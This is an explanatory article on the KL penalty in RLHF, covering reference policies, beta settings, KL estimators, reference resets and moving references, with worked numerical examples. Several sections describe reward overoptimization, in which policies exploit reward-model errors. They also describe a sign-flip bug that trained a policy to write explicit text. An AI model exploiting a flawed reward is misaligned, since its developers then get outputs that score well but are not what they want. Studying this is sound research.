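# Reference policies, resets and KL estimators in RLHF

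## What the KL penalty in RLHF is and what it is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a good summary. The training rewards the model for outputs that people would prefer. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier model. This penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

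A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore treats the model as a *policy*, written π, which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, they ask people to choose between responses to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to score the chosen responses higher. Finally, they train the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and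 each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a newer approach that keeps the final reinforcement learning step of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one. Many experiments on the KL penalty from 2025 and 2026 use such a checker. Their results apply only partly to RLHF, because a reliable checker gives the policy much less room to exploit errors in the reward.

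### The penalised objective

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing nonsense, as an early experiment at OpenAI shows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue passages from books and to summarise articles. In one test, an automatic sentiment score supplied the reward. Without the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly" instead of sentences.

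The usual remedy is to maximise the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with y sampled from π.

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the *reference policy* from which the penalty measures distance, and β is a positive number that sets how heavily distance counts against reward. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty into practice by changing the reward of each sampled response from r to

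R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The KL penalty lowers the reward for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference did and raises it for responses that it gives less often. The expected value of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's samples is KL(π‖π_ref).

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model was trained on samples from the original model, so its scores can be trusted only for roughly similar text, and the penalty keeps the policy producing such text. In the book-continuation tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labellers judged only style, and staying close to the reference model kept the text coherent and relevant to the passage. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty is meant to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses skills it had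 before.

The last of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons is that the penalty works as an entropy bonus. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y), is large when a policy spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always gives the same one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity behind this:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y)·log π_ref(y).

Lowering the KL divergence means raising the policy's entropy, raising the probability that the reference gives to the policy's responses, or both.

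Staying close to the reference helps keep a policy's text fluent, but it does not make the text good, because the reward still shapes what the policy writes. During the OpenAI project, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which trained the policy towards negative sentiment while still keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote fluent text of this kind whatever the prompt.

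### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. *Reverse KL*, the usual penalty in RLHF, averages over the policy's samples:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

*Forward KL* averages over the reference's samples:

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(y)·log(π_ref(y)/π(y)).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For a policy that gives each 0.5, reverse KL is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Forward KL is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. (With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.)

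Forward and reverse KL differ more when the policy stops producing a response altogether. A policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of only log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because the reference still produces B and the policy never does. Reverse KL is infinite when the policy produces a response that has zero probability under the reference. For this reason, textbooks call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) warns against applying these labels directly to RLHF, where the penalty also changes the target distribution.

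The KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, which is easy to compute for two responses but infeasible for real text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments allow more than 10^112 sequences. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from a few samples, usually with one of three formulas known as k1, k2 and k3.

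### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, give a short derivation. Fix one prompt. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and differentiate with respect to π(y):

r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

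Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating then yields

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the whole rescaled. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" and shows that the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_opt). Since Z does not depend on π, maximising penalised reward is the same thing as minimising a reverse KL to π_opt.

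If the two responses above have rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5, their weights are 0.9·exp(0) = 0.9 and 0.1·exp(2) ≈ 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. This policy has an average reward of 0.45 and a KL penalty of 0.5 × 0.41, so its net reward is about 0.25. Staying at the reference policy would give a net reward of 0.10. Always answering B would give the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × 2.30, for a net reward of −0.15.

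The same calculation at other values of β shows how strongly the coefficient matters:

| β | Probability of B | Reverse KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.004 |

Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one project therefore means little in another whose rewards have a different scale.

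Under the optimal policy, two responses with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out. If a checker accepts two solutions to a problem and the reference gives one of them four times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy, at any positive β. Without a penalty, nothing fixes that ratio, because every policy that always gives some correct answer earns the same reward, including one that gives only one of the correct answers. In the theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity then keeps falling as training goes on. Adding a KL term preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, provided that the base model is reasonably capable.

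Training may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of π_opt for a smaller, 124-million-parameter model by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their policies' reward was still significantly below the optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### How training follows the objective

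Training adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ, in small steps along the gradient of the objective. The difficulty is that θ affects which responses the policy samples, and a program cannot differentiate through a random draw. The *policy gradient* gets around this with an identity from calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), which turns the gradient of the average reward into another average:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y)·∇log π(y)].

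The factor ∇log π(y), called the *score function*, is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. For a language model, it is the sum of the gradients of each token's log-probability. To compute the update, we sample some responses and weight the score function of each by its reward.

The score function averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of B, controls the policy in the two-response example. At the reference, the score function is 0.9 for B and −0.1 for A, so the average is 0.1·0.9 − 0.9·0.1 = 0. Subtracting the same constant from every reward therefore does not change the expected gradient. Lambert explains that training algorithms subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, to make the gradient less noisy.

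The same fact shows why training can stop at π_opt. With β at 0.5, the penalised reward R at the optimum is about 0.25 for both A and B. When every response has the same R, the weighted average of the score function is zero, so the policy has no direction in which to improve.

Two algorithms appear throughout this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples and clips its objective to remove the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the batch was drawn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps this clipping but samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the batch, but not how far it moves from π_ref,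 so many small steps can add up to a large drift from the reference.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

A reward model imperfectly measures what people want, and a policy optimized hard against it learns to exploit its errors. The score used in training is the *proxy reward*, and a better measure of what developers want is the *gold reward*. *Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

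Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score first rose and later fell.

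Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with current models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They call a limit on divergence from a reference policy the "consensus recipe" against overoptimization. They find that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the budget by the same amount.

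This design cannot show the effect of labelling errors, because the gold model is correct by definition and human labellers are not. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policy copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A KL penalty can keep a policy producing text on which the reward model predicts the labels well, but it cannot correct errors in the labels.

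### Measuring diversity

Entropy is the easiest measure of diversity to compute, because training already produces the token probabilities. Researchers usually report it per token, averaged over positions. It can be high even when a policy always uses the same method, because varied wording also raises it.

Counting distinct outputs measures diversity more directly but requires a definition of "distinct". Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a path-finding task in which each route passes through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits, and counted the categories in 64 samples. Adding a diversity reward to GRPO clearly raised this count, but the difference did not show up in token entropy.

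For problems with checkable answers, the standard measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A policy that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a policy that always solves the first problem and never the second. At k = 16, the first policy is close to 100% and the second is still at 50%. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how pass@1 often improves in RLVR while pass@k gets worse.

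A model can also have higher token entropy than another but lower pass@k. On science questions with a checker, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the training. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation had higher token entropy and slightly higher pass@1 (72.7% against 71.9%), but much lower pass@16 (78.7% against 83.6%). Pass@16 is a rough guide here because the questions were multiple-choice, and 16 attempts also give credit for guessing.

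### Setting β

Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients for summarisation: 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each step:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

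new β = old β × (1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the KL exceeds the target, which pulls the policy back towards the reference, and falls when the KL is below the target. With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. Even at this maximum rate, β takes about 35 steps to double, so the controller can correct slow drift but cannot stop a sudden jump. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, or roughly 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token.

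According to Lambert's lecture, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or to none. Many RLVR recipes omit the penalty, as do recent recipes for multi-turn, tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. For one such agent, TMax, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This supports dropping the penalty when a checker supplies the reward, but gives little support for dropping it in RLHF, where a reward model does.

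### What the formula leaves open

Two teams can write down the same objective and train quite differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, describe the options as scattered across the literature and often entangled with corrections for older samples. Anyone who implements the penalty has to settle:

- which model serves as π_ref (most often the SFT model, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve);
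- whether π_ref stays fixed or gives way during training to a newer copy of the policy, which permits more movement and perhaps more overoptimization;
- which formula estimates the divergence from samples;
- whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, as in PPO-based RLHF, or differentiates it as part of the loss, as in GRPO;
- whether the divergence compares whole responses or next-token distributions, and how to correct for samples from an older policy;
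- whether to penalise reverse KL, forward KL or some other divergence;
- how large β should be, and whether the reward is reliable enough to do without it.

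## Which model serves as the reference

A training run can involve several language models, and papers name them inconsistently. Most recipes freeze the reference policy for the whole run, though some replace it during training. PPO's older policy, the model that generates the samples, and the teacher in distillation all appear in similar-looking formulas but serve different purposes.

### Models that resemble the reference

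PPO and GRPO clip the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the policy at the start of the current batch. In *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, each batch holds 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the current policy replaces π_old after 16 gradient steps. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token's probability can rise by about a fifth per batch, so ten batches could raise it sixfold. A KL penalty against a frozen reference would apply to the whole increase, adding up to about 1.8β each time the policy produced the token.

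The model that generates the samples should be identical to π_old, but in practice it can differ because labs usually generate responses with separate inference software, whose token probabilities do not exactly match those of the training software. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open models, multiplies the loss by a capped importance weight to adjust for this mismatch. For tool-using agents, Lambert considers drift from the sampling model the main cause of failure now, ahead of drift from the initial model. In the TMax experiments, instabilities did not appear in tasks under five turns and grew once a task passed ten. The newer remedies ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training models, but this does not keep the policy near π_ref.

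Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. One version samples from the student π and minimises KL(π‖π_T), where π_T is the teacher. This loss has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, and it is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, which is the goal of distillation. In RLHF, the reward should move the policy away from the reference, and the KL term penalises that movement. If every response earned the same reward, the penalised objective would reduce to distillation from π_ref.

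Inconsistent notation and terminology add to the confusion. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) uses π_old for the frozen pretrained model that serves as its reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) uses "reference policy" for both PPO's previous iterate and the frozen SFT model.

### The reference's two jobs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as "a language prior and a trust region". These terms match two purposes of the penalty from the previous section, which are to keep text fluent and to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model was accurate.

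Any good language model can keep text fluent, because it gives garbled strings a very low probability. To keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, the reference should resemble the model that produced the responses labellers compared. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes that both responses in every comparison are sampled from the reference. Its bound on the loss from an imperfect reward model is then proportional to C/n, where n is the number of comparisons and C is a coverage constant, the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can take for policies within a given KL distance of the reference. A large C means that a policy can often produce responses that are rare in the reward model's training data. If the comparisons came from some other model, C would no longer describe how well that data covers the policy's responses.

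The SFT model can do both jobs when labellers compare its own samples. If they instead compared responses from a later policy, after some reinforcement learning, the reward model would be most reliable near that policy, and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model would discourage responses that the reward model can score reliably. Using a pretrained model as the reference can permit responses that the reward model can't score reliably. For example, a pretrained model may give a reasonable probability to a fluent story in reply to a request for a summary, although a reward model for summaries was not trained on stories. The trust region matters much less when the reward comes from a checker, because a checker is not trained on samples.

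### SFT and pretrained models

The reference is usually the SFT model. Training also starts the policy from this model, so the KL divergence begins at zero. Cha and Cho observe that researchers have paid little attention to which model should be the reference, and they warn against using one that has lost rare but desirable behaviours.

The exact solution from the previous section shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Suppose that one response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good response by e^10, or about 22,000. The optimal policy then gives that response a probability of 96% if its probability under the reference is one in a thousand, but only 2% if it is one in a million. Training may not reach even 2%, because a policy that starts at the reference would need about a million samples to produce the response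 once.

Cha and Cho tested the idea with small SmolLM2 models. One pipeline ran PPO on a 360-million-parameter model and then distilled it to 135 million parameters. The other distilled first and ran PPO on the smaller model. Running PPO first gave higher reward and broader coverage, averaged over three seeds. The reward was the likelihood of a sentence under another model, which stood in for a perfect judge, so there were no reward-model errors for the policy to exploit. The pipelines also differed in model size and starting policy, so the gain cannot be credited to the reference alone.

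A pretrained model, or one with little fine-tuning, usually produces more varied responses than a heavily fine-tuned one. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each school maths problem from Gemma-2-2B at different stages of SFT. The solutions became more alike in their answers, arithmetic steps and meaning as fine-tuning continued. The optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions among equally rewarded responses, so it can retain more variety when the reference is an earlier model. But a pretrained model has not learned to follow instructions, so in RLHF a penalty towards it would partly undo the SFT stage. It is a more natural reference when reinforcement learning starts directly from the pretrained model, as in some RLVR.

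### Averaged weights

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that compare references directly under a learned reward model. They trained two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their weights to make a third model, or "model soup". They then used PPO to train a policy that started from one of the SFT models, with a penalty on its distance from the soup. Even before reinforcement learning, averaged models scored higher on the reward model than either of the models they combined.

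GPT-4-Turbo judged the soup version against ordinary PPO on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the soup version won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons. Most comparisons were ties. With Llama2-7B, it won 102, lost 62 and tied 335 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, it won 477 and lost 447, a gap that chance could easily explain. Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline, since it beat the SFT models in only 50.4% to 50.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard.

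The experiment changed β as well as the reference. Chegini and colleagues used the best value they found for each method, which was 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.01 for the soup. Ordinary PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, so the soup seems to work with a much weaker penalty. We cannot tell from the win rates how much of the gain came from the soup and how much from the weaker penalty.

A high β did not work with the soup as the reference, because responses shrank towards zero length. An empty response has a KL divergence of zero from any reference, so a policy that starts out different from its reference can reduce its penalty by writing less. A policy that starts as a copy of its reference has no initial penalty to reduce.

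Chegini and colleagues also tried the second SFT model alone as the reference, which lowered Mistral-7B's win rate against ordinary PPO on Arena-Hard to 43%. They attribute this to a low-reward region around the second model. But the two SFT models differed only in their random seed, so the mismatch between the reference and the starting policy may matter as much.

Averaging can also improve the starting policy. Dang and colleagues averaged an early SFT checkpoint with a late one, and the resulting model had higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one. GRPO with a checker then reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from this model than when it started from either an early or a late checkpoint. This is evidence that the averaged model is a better starting policy, but only indirect evidence that it is a better reference.

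### Several references at once

Developers can also penalise distance from several references π_1, …, π_K, giving each a weight α_i, with the weights summing to one:

E[r(x, y)] − β·Σ α_i·KL(π‖π_i).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution. The policy's own log-probability appears in every KL term, and the weights sum to one, so the terms combine into

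Σ α_i·KL(π‖π_i) = KL(π‖g) − log F,

where g(y) = Π π_i(y)^α_i / F, and F is the number that makes the probabilities in g sum to one. F does not depend on the policy. Several references therefore act as a single one, their weighted geometric mean g, and the solution takes the familiar form:

π_opt(y) = g(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose one reference gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.5. With equal weights, g is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If A earns a reward of 0, B earns 1, and β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.71. That probability would be 0.45 with only the first reference and 0.88 with only the second. Training code can replace log π_ref with the weighted average of the references' log-probabilities without computing F, but it has to run every reference on every response.

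With reverse KL, any one reference can make a response very unlikely, so using several may not preserve diversity, even though the paper presents them partly as a remedy for the narrowness of a single model. If one reference gives B a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it one in a million, g gives it only about 0.1%. A response keeps some probability only if every reference gives it some. Forward KL leads instead to the ordinary weighted average of the references, which covers everything that any of them would produce.

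Chegini and colleagues tried averaging two reverse KL penalties, one for each reference model, with Mistral-7B and a learned reward model. The resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on one benchmark and 48% on another. Averaging the penalties is equivalent to using the normalized geometric mean of the two reference models' probabilities as the reference. A soup, which averages the models' weights, gives a different distribution, so this result is not evidence against it.

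### The case for no reference

*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty suits RLHF, where the aim is to change a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model. It considers the restriction unnecessary when training a model to reason at length, which may require moving a long way. DAPO's reward is +1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem and −1 otherwise, which avoids a reward model's errors.

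DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, to 50%, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. The paper added five changes one at a time to measure what each contributed, but removing the KL penalty was not one of them. The result therefore shows that training can succeed without a reference, but not how much the penalty would have lowered the score.

*Olmo 3* calls removing the KL loss "common practice" and cites GLM-4.5, an open model, as a precedent. It says that removing the loss allows less restricted updates and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". Olmo 3 was trained with verifiable rewards in maths and other domains, so this is only weak evidence that the penalty can be dropped in RLHF. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model during training.

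Other published recipes also remove the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to produce very long reasoning, follows DAPO in doing so. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the Kimi recipes use no reference policy. In contrast, open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training library, keeps the penalty with a fixed β of 0.05. This value is hard to compare with the 0.2 that Chegini and colleagues used for PPO, because the rewards differ in scale.

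Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* keeps the penalty but applies it selectively. Vassoyan and colleagues taught an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to a certain length by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, to teach it to add longer numbers. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the pretrained model tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. The model was much less certain about these tokens than about the rest.

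Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty at each position by a power of

J = (H_max − H)/H_max,

where H is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token distribution and H_max is the largest possible entropy. J is one when the pretrained model is certain and zero when it considers every token equally likely, so the policy can move freely where the reference has little idea what comes next. On eight-digit sums, after pretraining on up to seven digits, this version clearly outperformed the standard penalty. Under the standard penalty, the policy often slipped back to its initial probabilities on critical tokens. The main comparison did not include training with no penalty at all, so the experiment supports adjusting the penalty more than abandoning it.

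### What can go wrong without one

Without a penalty, nothing fixes the proportions among equally good answers, and training can collapse onto one of them. Dang and colleagues prove this for a one-step problem with K good answers, which earn a reward of 1, and one bad answer, which earns 0. The policy is a softmax over one parameter per answer. It learns from fresh samples using either REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, or a simplified GRPO without clipping. If the step size is small enough, the probability of one good answer approaches 1 as training continues.

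Under REINFORCE, the expected change in an answer's parameter is the step size times p_i·(r_i − average reward), where p_i is the answer's current probability. Suppose two good answers, each with reward 1, have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer with reward 0 has probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so with a step size of one the expected changes are 0.10 and 0.06 for the good answers and −0.16 for the bad one. The more common good answer gains more, although both earn the same reward. Once the bad answer has almost vanished, the expected changes approach zero, but each update still raises the probability of whichever good answer was sampled. These random changes continue until one answer has nearly all the probability.

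The theorem gives no rate for the collapse. GRPO makes no update when every response in a group earns the same reward, so updates become rare as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. Real language models also share parameters between answers and train for a limited time. Still, Dang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they continued training Qwen-2.5-0.5B with PPO on school maths problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k for larger k could fall.

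If REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the initial policy converges, the good answers provably keep their initial proportions relative to one another, as in the exact solution. The penalty therefore cannot add variety that the reference lacks.

Developers who drop the KL penalty can slow the loss of entropy in other ways. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 to give unlikely tokens more room. This kept entropy higher and added two percentage points on AIME, but unlike a KL penalty, it does not preserve the relative probabilities of any particular model.

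*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its experiments, a one-layer transformer learned to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, and a checker rewarded valid paths. Without a penalty, the policy reached 100% training accuracy but eventually gave only one path for each pair of endpoints, even when sampled 100 times. Test accuracy fell as diversity disappeared. With a penalty, the policy kept several paths, and a larger β preserved more of them but reduced training accuracy more.

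The paper's formula for where training settles gives each possible next step either zero probability or a probability proportional to

π_ref(step)·exp(p/β),

where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. A valid step that the reference rarely takes is therefore less likely to disappear, but it also struggles to become common. This is why the authors limit the penalty's benefit to capable initial models and expect it to hinder learning when the model is weak. The main experiments varied β, not the quality of the initial model, so the claim about weak models rests on the formula. It fits DAPO's case, where the initial model scored close to 0% on AIME and had little correct behaviour to preserve.

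## Replacing the reference during training

A frozen reference penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones. As a policy improves at a new task, it usually moves further from its starting model, and the penalty grows. Some developers therefore update the reference during training, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the original model.

### Resets and moving averages

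A *reference reset*, or hard reset, copies the policy's weights θ into the reference:

θ_ref ← θ, every R steps or whenever progress stalls.

The policy does not change at a reset. The KL divergence drops to zero because the policy and the reference are now identical, and then grows again until the next reset.

An *EMA reference* moves a little at a time. After each training step, or every few steps, the code mixes a share μ of the policy's weights into the reference:

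θ_ref ← (1 − μ)·θ_ref + μ·θ.

This makes the reference an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past weights, in which older weights count for less. With μ = 0.01, the starting model's share halves about every 69 updates. Setting μ to 0 freezes the reference, and setting it to 1 resets the reference at every update. Neither method needs more memory than an ordinary KL penalty, since the training code already stores a reference model.

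Despite its similar name, Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) resets the policy instead of the reference. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, note that Elastic Reset also keeps a moving average of the weights but does not use that average as the reference. Resetting the policy undoes some of what training has changed, whereas resetting the reference keeps those changes and stops penalising them.

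### What repeated resets add up to

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where a series of resets leads in theory. Call the training between two resets a stage, and suppose that every stage reaches its optimum. The exact solution then applies to each stage in turn, with ∝ meaning "equal up to a constant":

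π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(2r(y)/β)

Here π_0 is the first reference. Each stage multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(r(y)/(β/k)).

This is the policy that a single run against π_0 would reach with a coefficient of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.1 therefore give the same result as one run at β = 0.02. Here k is the number of stages, and five stages need only four resets.

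The earlier two-response example, in which the reference gives the rewarded response B a probability of 0.1, shows how the distance builds up when β is 1 in every stage:

| Stage | Equivalent β for a single run | Probability of B | KL from the stage's own reference (nats) | KL from the first reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
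| 4 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The policy ends each of the five stages at most 0.12 nats from that stage's reference, and these distances sum to 0.42. But the final policy is 1.96 nats from the first reference. A developer who watched only the KL in the training loss would greatly underestimate how far the policy had moved overall.

The derivation assumes that the reward, the prompts and β stay the same throughout, and that the policy can represent every intermediate optimum. Its strongest assumption is that each stage runs until the policy reaches that stage's optimum. Ziegler and colleagues' policies had not reached their optimum after two million samples, so a stage of a few hundred steps will often end before the policy gets there. The policy then usually moves less than β/k implies.

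Ackermann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts under a learned reward model. One run kept a frozen reference with β = 0.06. The other used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. The formula predicts that the two runs will match after five stages, or 1,000 steps. At step 1,200, their proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward.

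The formula also explains why β values from runs with and without resets are not comparable. For this model, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best β between 0.03 and 0.08 with a frozen reference, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets.

Lowering β can give the same final optimum as resetting the reference, but the policy takes a different path during training. With resets, each stage begins with no penalty, and the penalty then keeps the policy near where the previous stage ended. With a low β and a frozen reference, the penalty pulls the policy weakly towards the original model throughout. Training rarely reaches the optimum in practice, so the path can affect where the policy ends up.

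### Moving references in preference training and RLHF

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, added both kinds of update to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have already compared, without sampling new responses or training a separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimises −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

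m = β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

The margin m measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the reference does. The size of the gradient is proportional to σ(−m), which starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when m reaches 3. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets m to zero, which brings σ(−m) back to 0.5.

Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to correct a known problem with DPO. During training, the probabilities of both responses in a pair usually fall, so some probability must move to responses outside the dataset. They suspect that the loss becomes too flat for training to reverse this. In a small artificial task, ordinary DPO gave some probability to sequences outside its data. The versions with a moving reference, called TR-DPO, gave these sequences less.

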